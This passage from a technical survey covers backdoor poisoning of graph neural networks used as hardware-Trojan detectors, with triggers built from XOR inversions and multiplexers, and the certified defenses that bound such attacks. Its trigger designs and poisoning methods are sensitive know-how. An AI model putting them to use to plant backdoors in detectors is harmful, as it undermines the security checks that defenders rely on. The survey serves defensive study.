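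Random triggers fail when the graph must remain valid. In *PoisonedGNN*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) applied SBA's random rewiring to c17, a tiny benchmark circuit. The result could not be built because it broke basic rules of circuit design, such as the rule that only one gate may drive a wire.

### PoisonedGNN: inverting a signal an even number of times

Their own trigger works because inverting a bit twice restores it. If an adder outputs 10110010, an XOR with eight 1s gives 01001101, and a second XOR gives 10110010. The attacker inserts an even number of these XORs, 12 in one example, between the original result and the output. The circuit still computes the same answer, but its graph has a long new chain of nodes.

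Alrahis and colleagues also considered adding and subtracting constants, which would preserve the function too. In their example, however, only one of eight bits changed during simulation, whereas the inversions change every bit. Testing tools look for parts that stay inactive.

The attacker is a company hired to train the detector. With triggers 20 percent as large as the circuit and 20 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack had an ASR of 100 percent against GNN4IP and did not reduce accuracy on clean pairs. Against GNN4TJ, the average ASR rose from 83 percent to 100 percent when the trigger size increased from 20 to 30 percent of the circuit.

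The GNN4TJ results are hard to interpret because the three test sets contained only five, five and eight circuits. In one experiment with randomized smoothing, the detector labeled every circuit Trojan-free. Its accuracy was 20 percent on the two smaller sets and 12.5 percent on the third, so each set had just one Trojan-free circuit. A detector that never reports a Trojan has an ASR of 100 percent. This may explain part of the attack's success, since the backdoored detectors averaged only 57 percent accuracy on clean circuits with the smaller triggers, compared with about 82 percent for clean detectors.

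A more basic weakness is that synthesis removes the trigger. Before manufacture, synthesis software turns the code into logic gates and removes redundant steps. When Alrahis and colleagues synthesized designs with and without the trigger, the resulting gates were identical. This helps the attacker, because the chip contains the Trojan but no trace of the trigger. But the researchers acknowledge that a defender can also remove the trigger by optimizing the design before giving it to the detector.

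### A second network that recognizes the trigger

Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, used the same inversions but a different kind of backdoor, called BadGNN. The attacker trains one network normally to detect Trojans and another to detect the trigger. If y is 1 when the first network finds a Trojan, and x is 1 when the other finds the trigger, the combined system reports

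$$z = y \wedge \neg x$$

It therefore reports a Trojan only when the trigger is absent. The Trojan detector trains on clean data, so accuracy on clean circuits drops only when the other network wrongly detects a trigger in one.

With triggers half the size of the circuit, the ASR was 100 percent on all three test sets, and accuracy matched that of the clean detector. With triggers 20 percent of the circuit's size, the ASR was 80, 80 and 87.5 percent. The test sets have four, four and seven infected circuits, which cannot produce these rates, so the rates seem to include the Trojan-free circuit as well.

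BadGNN would also be easier to find than a backdoor hidden in a network's weights. The user specifies the network's architecture in this scenario, so inspecting the delivered model could reveal the additional network. A user who sees only the predictions could not make this check.

### GRAFT: multiplexers as triggers

Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026), in *GRAFT*, argue that long chains of inversions look artificial and could attract attention. Their triggers use multiplexers, common components that pass on one of two inputs, a or b, depending on a control signal s:

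$$\text{out} = (\neg s \wedge a) \vee (s \wedge b)$$

If the attacker connects the same signal to both inputs, so that b = a, the output is always a. The multiplexer adds nodes and edges to the graph without changing what the circuit does.

The attacker chooses and places the pattern much as in Motif-Backdoor, but considers subgraphs of up to five nodes and prefers those with few edges because they are easier to build into a circuit.

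GRAFT had an attack success rate of 98 to 100 percent against Trojan detection and close to 100 percent against piracy detection. The circuits' function did not change in a test with 100,000 inputs, as expected from the formula.

The experiments use the same small Trojan test sets as PoisonedGNN. The lowest poisoning rate, 5 percent, amounts to about one training circuit. ASR is at least 98 percent even after so little poisoning, so a clean detector might also miss these Trojans. The two papers define "backdoor accuracy" differently. In *GRAFT* it means accuracy on circuits with the trigger, so a low value is good for the attacker, while in *PoisonedGNN* it means accuracy on clean circuits.

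Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao do not report whether their triggers survive synthesis. A multiplexer with identical inputs is redundant, so standard optimization would probably remove it along with the inversions. Until someone tests this, GRAFT's main advantage over PoisonedGNN is that its parts look more natural.

### Where validity checks help

Validity rules block carelessly designed triggers in molecules and circuits, but an attacker who knows the rules can design triggers that satisfy them. A defender can sometimes add protection by simplifying each input before passing it to the model.

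| Domain | What the rules block | What still passes | Could simplification remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | Deleted calls | Calls with no effect | Partly |
| Molecules | Impossible bonds and mismatched graphs | A real chemical group | No |
| Circuits | Random rewiring | Redundant logic | Yes for PoisonedGNN, probably for GRAFT |
| Transactions | Changes to past payments | New payments | No |

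Simplification is most promising for circuits, because chip designers already have software that removes redundant logic. An attacker would need a trigger that the software cannot recognize as redundant, and Alrahis and colleagues suggest adding conditional statements for this purpose but leave it to future work. For apps, a defender can delete code that obviously does nothing, but no program can identify all code that does nothing, and an attacker can disguise it. A molecule has no redundant atoms, so a defender has to look for the trigger in other ways.

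There appear to be no publicly documented attacks of this kind outside research. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical supplier who corrupts a retailer's model for screening cosmetic ingredients. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a laboratory that saw the resulting errors might blame them on noisy measurements.

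## Certified robustness

Researchers have tested the defenses described so far against particular attacks, so a new attack may get past them. A certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change a prediction. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows exactly how the defense works.

### Two different guarantees

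A test-time certificate concerns a fixed model g and an input graph G:

$$g(G') = g(G) \quad\text{for every } G' \text{ within } m \text{ changes of } G$$

Even if the model already contains a backdoor, it gives a triggered graph the same label as the clean graph, provided the trigger makes at most m changes.

A training certificate concerns the data D on which the owner trains the model:

$$g_{D'}(x) = g_D(x) \quad\text{for every } D' \text{ within } r \text{ changes of } D$$

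Only this second guarantee addresses the poisoning that implants the backdoor. If the attacker made at most r changes to the training data, the poisoning did not change the label predicted for x. However, the guarantee compares the clean and poisoned models on the same input x, so it does not cover a trigger that also fools a clean model, as DPGBA's sometimes did.

A defender usually receives the triggered graph and never sees the clean original. A test-time certificate is still useful because it covers removing a trigger as well as adding one. If the received graph has a certified size of 5, removing a trigger that made up to five changes would not alter the label.

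Neither guarantee proves that a prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy at size m, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified size of at least m. A useful baseline is a model that gives every input the same label. No attack can change its predictions, so with two equally common classes its certified accuracy is 50 percent at every size.

### Randomized subsampling

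When Zhang and colleagues introduced SBA, they also adapted a certificate called randomized subsampling to defend against it. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. List every pair of nodes in the test graph, whether or not the pair has an edge.
2. Keep a random 10 percent of the pairs as they are, and delete any edges between the others.
3. Recompute features that depend on the edges, such as each node's degree.
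4. Classify the result, repeat this for 100 random samples, and take the majority label.

The certified number of altered pairs, R, is the largest integer for which

$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - p)\binom{s}{z}$$

Here s is the number of node pairs in the graph, z is the number kept in each sample, and $\binom{s}{z}$ is the number of ways to choose z pairs out of s. The quantity p is a lower bound on the probability that a random sample gets the majority label.

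Dividing both sides by $\binom{s}{z}$ turns the left side into q, the probability that a sample contains none of the R altered pairs. The trigger does not change these samples. Even if all the other samples switch to the target class, the majority label keeps a share of at least p − (1 − q), which is more than half when q > 1.5 − p.

A Twitter graph with 63 nodes has s = 1,953 pairs, and each sample keeps z = 196 of them. Suppose all 100 samples get the same label. If the true probability of that label were 0.933, this would happen once in a thousand tries, so p is about 0.933 at 99.9 percent confidence. The probability q must then be greater than 0.567.

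| Altered pairs | Chance that a sample contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.530 |
| 38 | 0.017 |

The certificate therefore covers R = 5 altered node pairs. A trigger with t nodes alters at most t(t − 1)/2 pairs, which is three pairs for three nodes and six for four, so the certificate covers any trigger of up to three nodes. SBA's trigger on Twitter had 13 nodes and changed about 38 pairs by the earlier estimate.

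More samples would hardly help. Even if p were exactly 1, R would rise only to 6, enough for a four-node trigger. Larger graphs don't help either, because q is close to 0.9^R at any size. Keeping only 5 percent of the pairs would cover five nodes, but the model would have less to base its prediction on. The Reddit triggers in *BadImplant* have about 39 nodes, far more than the certificate could cover, so it is not surprising that the attack succeeds against a related voting defense.

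The vote can help against triggers that are too large for the certificate to cover. On the Twitter dataset, it lowered SBA's ASR by 39 percentage points and accuracy by 2 points when the trigger was 20 percent of the average graph's size. When the trigger was 30 percent of that size, the ASR fell by less than 1 point. This is probably because each sample contains about 4 altered pairs from the smaller trigger but about 8 from the larger one, and 8 may be enough to activate the backdoor.

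The defender also has to train the model on subsampled graphs. Without this training, the vote had an accuracy of 43 percent and an attack success rate (ASR) of 97 percent on the Twitter dataset, because the model had not been trained on graphs with most of their edges missing. With the training, accuracy was 69 percent and the ASR was 35 percent. A clean model without the vote put 24 percent of the triggered graphs in the target class, so the defense removed most of the backdoor's effect.

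### Dividing the graph and counting votes

Certificates based on random samples have a small chance of being wrong. A defender can avoid this by dividing the graph into parts with a fixed rule. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a hash function that turns the names of an edge's two endpoints into a number from 1 to T. Each part keeps all the nodes but only the edges with its number. The model classifies every part, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

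If the two leading labels have $c_a$ and $c_b$ votes, the certified size is

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A vote of 70 to 30 tolerates 19 changed votes, which would make it 51 to 49. A twentieth change would produce a tie. M can never exceed half the number of parts.

Dividing the graph by edges gives weak protection against node injection, since an injected node with 100 edges could change 100 votes. Li and Wang's second version replaces each edge with two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. A node can influence others only through its outgoing edges, so an injected node changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. A three-node trigger of the kind used by GTA and UGBA could change at most three votes.

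In graph classification, pooling would otherwise include the features of isolated nodes in every part, so the edge version deletes these nodes and the node version keeps only the nodes assigned to each part.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70 percent for nodes at size 200 and about 60 percent for graphs at size 10. The largest certified sizes were 200 for nodes and 25 for graphs. The defense lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 5 points in most tests, but it takes roughly T times as long as running the model once. On Cora-ML, testing took about 7.4 seconds with the defense and 0.01 without it, while an older certificate based on random samples took 1,658 seconds. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, the defense increased testing time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72 to 68 percent.

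#### What the votes depend on

The certified sizes for nodes are large partly because each vote uses so little of the graph. A certified size of 200 requires at least 400 parts. The average node in Cora-ML has 5.6 links, so it has no links in at least 394 of those parts, where the model can use only the node's own features. A model that ignored edges would be immune to any number of added nodes and edges.

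This reliance on the node's own features also leaves a gap in the theorem's proof, which considers only how an altered node affects other nodes. In node classification, every part includes the attacked node's own features, so changing them could change every vote. The theorem as stated does not exclude this case, but its proof does not cover a feature trigger such as SPEAR's.

Li and Wang designed AGNNCert for clean models and warn that a backdoor could narrow the gap between the votes. The vote formula still holds for a backdoored model, but a narrower gap means a smaller certified size. Li and colleagues found that *BadGCL* can still succeed against AGNNCert. If a node's certified size covers the trigger, the attack can succeed on that node only if the vote already favored the target class without the trigger.

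### A certificate for a backdoored federated model

Yang and colleagues proposed a similar certificate in 2024 for graph classifiers that malicious clients have already backdoored. They divide the node features as well as the edges into parts. Each part keeps the features of its own nodes and sets the rest to zero, so altering one edge or one node's features can change at most one vote.

On Bitcoin, certified accuracy at size 13 was 44 percent with 30 parts and 58 percent with 50. The largest certified size was 13 with 30 parts and 23 with 50. Accuracy without an attack or a defense was 73 percent.

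Bitcoin's two classes are equally common, so giving every transaction the same label would be about 50 percent accurate. The certificate with 50 parts did only slightly better than that, and the one with 30 parts did worse. An average Bitcoin graph has about 12 nodes and 21 edges, so by a rough estimate, half of the 50 parts contain no edges or features, and their votes can depend only on the number of nodes.

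Fine-tuning the model on small parts of graphs raised certified accuracy on the smaller, sparser datasets but lowered it on the larger, denser ones, perhaps because a small part of a dense graph differs too much from the whole.

Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero on all six datasets, meaning that the vote never put their triggered graphs in the target class. They tested only one attack here, so other triggers might still succeed. On the four two-class datasets, the vote also labeled all of these graphs correctly, but a vote that always returned the non-target class would achieve both results. On two of those datasets, MUTAG and PROTEINS, certified accuracy on clean graphs was well below ordinary accuracy.

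### Certificates for poisoned training data

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply division and voting to training. Their defense, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into S parts and trains S classifiers, the first on all the first parts, the second on all the second parts, and so on. It divides each test graph the same way and counts one vote from each classifier. A change to the training data reaches only a few classifiers, so the vote formula again gives a certified size.

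By default, PGNNCert used 50 classifiers for node classification and 60 for graph classification. The largest perturbation sizes it certified were half those numbers, 25 and 30. The next table compares its ordinary accuracy with that of a single GCN and of AGNNCert. In each cell, the first number is for division by edges and the second is for division by nodes.

| Dataset | GCN | AGNNCert | PGNNCert |
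|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70%, 68% | 68%, 68% |
| Pubmed | 86% | 81%, 82% | 83%, 85% |
| Amazon-C (products) | 81% | 76%, 76% | 81%, 81% |
| AIDS | 99% | 98%, 96% | 88%, 96% |
| MUTAG | 71% | 66%, 65% | 64%, 64% |
| DD | 80% | 79%, 81% | 79%, 77% |

Accuracy usually falls modestly, although 88 percent on the AIDS dataset is not far above the 80 percent that always predicting the larger class would achieve.

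Certified accuracy falls much faster as the attacker makes more changes. The table below shows certified accuracy on two protein datasets by the total number of edges altered in the training set. Bagging is an older method that trains each classifier on a random sample of the training examples.

| Altered edges | PROTEINS: bagging, by edges, by nodes | DD: bagging, by edges, by nodes |
|---|---|---|
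| 0 | 76, 74, 78% | 79, 79, 77% |
| 5 | 21, 52, 47% | 31, 58, 34% |
| 10 | 0, 26, 10% | 0, 33, 1% |
| 15 | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 6, 0% |

PGNNCert is clearly better than bagging. But about 60 percent of the proteins in PROTEINS belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would do better than PGNNCert at five or more altered edges.

PGNNCert also does not cover false labels, which most backdoor attacks need. In graph classification, each part of a graph inherits the graph's label, so a single false label reaches every classifier. The same happens in node classification, where all the classifiers train on the same labels. The certificate could cover a small clean-label attack that injects nodes, but not one that alters the features of labeled nodes, because those features also reach every classifier.

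The usual poisoning budgets are too large for the certificates to cover. The smallest budget in the UGBA experiments, 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, adds 30 nodes to the graph because each trigger has three nodes. SBA's 49 poisoned Twitter graphs contain roughly 1,900 altered node pairs. PGNNCert may still resist attacks beyond its certified size. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 67.5 to 66.1 percent after 40 changes by Metattack, an older poisoning attack without a trigger.

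### Covering false labels

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the labels into parts and train a separate classifier on each part, so that each label affects only one classifier. They found that this works poorly on its own because graph datasets have few labels and few edges. With 40 percent of Cora-ML's nodes labeled, 281 parts would contain about four labels each, fewer than the dataset's seven classes. With 80 parts, accuracy was already close to 40 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for a GCN trained on all the labels. Image datasets are easier to divide. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an earlier method used 1,000 parts and had a certified accuracy of 50 percent against 392 false labels.

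Dividing the edges causes a similar problem. With more than about 50 parts, Cora-ML's nodes have almost no neighbors in each part, and the classifiers do no better than a model that ignores edges. PGNNCert used 50 parts on this dataset, so its certificates for node classification may have the same problem.

Gosch and colleagues' method, ST-GPA, fills in labels and edges missing from each part. It spreads the part's labels to neighboring nodes, trains a network on the enlarged set, and adds the network's most confident predictions as further labels. It adds edges using link prediction. A poisoned label may spread within its own part, but this does not weaken the certificate, which already assumes that the attacker controls that part's vote. The paper reports much stronger guarantees than plain division, with competitive accuracy.

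ST-GPA can certify robustness to false labels and altered edges together by adding up both kinds of change. Suppose an attacker who controls existing accounts poisons 10 nodes by giving each a false label and a new link, then adds another link to the target node. This makes 21 changes, and a vote needs at least 42 parts to tolerate them.

The last link counts toward the total only if the attacked node is already in the training graph. The certificate does not cover a trigger added to a graph that arrives after training. It also assumes that the attacker adds no nodes and changes no features, so it does not cover UGBA's injected nodes or SPEAR's feature triggers.

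The vote formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every classifier trained on a poisoned part switches its vote to the runner-up class. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) seeks exact certificates for such votes when the attacker changes labels.

### Covering the poisoning and the trigger together

A complete certificate against backdoors must account for changes to both the training data and the test input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) does this for machine learning in general. The defender repeatedly draws a random subset of the training examples, adds noise to their features and labels, trains a model, and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. Averaging over many runs limits how much any small set of changes can affect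 the prediction.

The certificate sets separate limits on the number of training examples the attacker can alter and on the size of the changes to each example's features, each example's label, and the test input. A defender can therefore work out, for example, how large a trigger the model tolerates if the attacker has poisoned ten examples.

The framework assumes the attacker replaces training examples but does not add or delete any. This suits graph classification better than node classification, where one injected node can change the neighborhoods of many training nodes. Each of those nodes might then count toward the limit on altered examples, which would quickly be used up.

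*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) addresses both kinds of attack on graphs. Rose and Oprea describe this line of work as using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. The kernel makes the effect of training simple enough to bound by linear programming, a standard optimization method. Such a certificate may hold only approximately for the narrower networks that people normally use.
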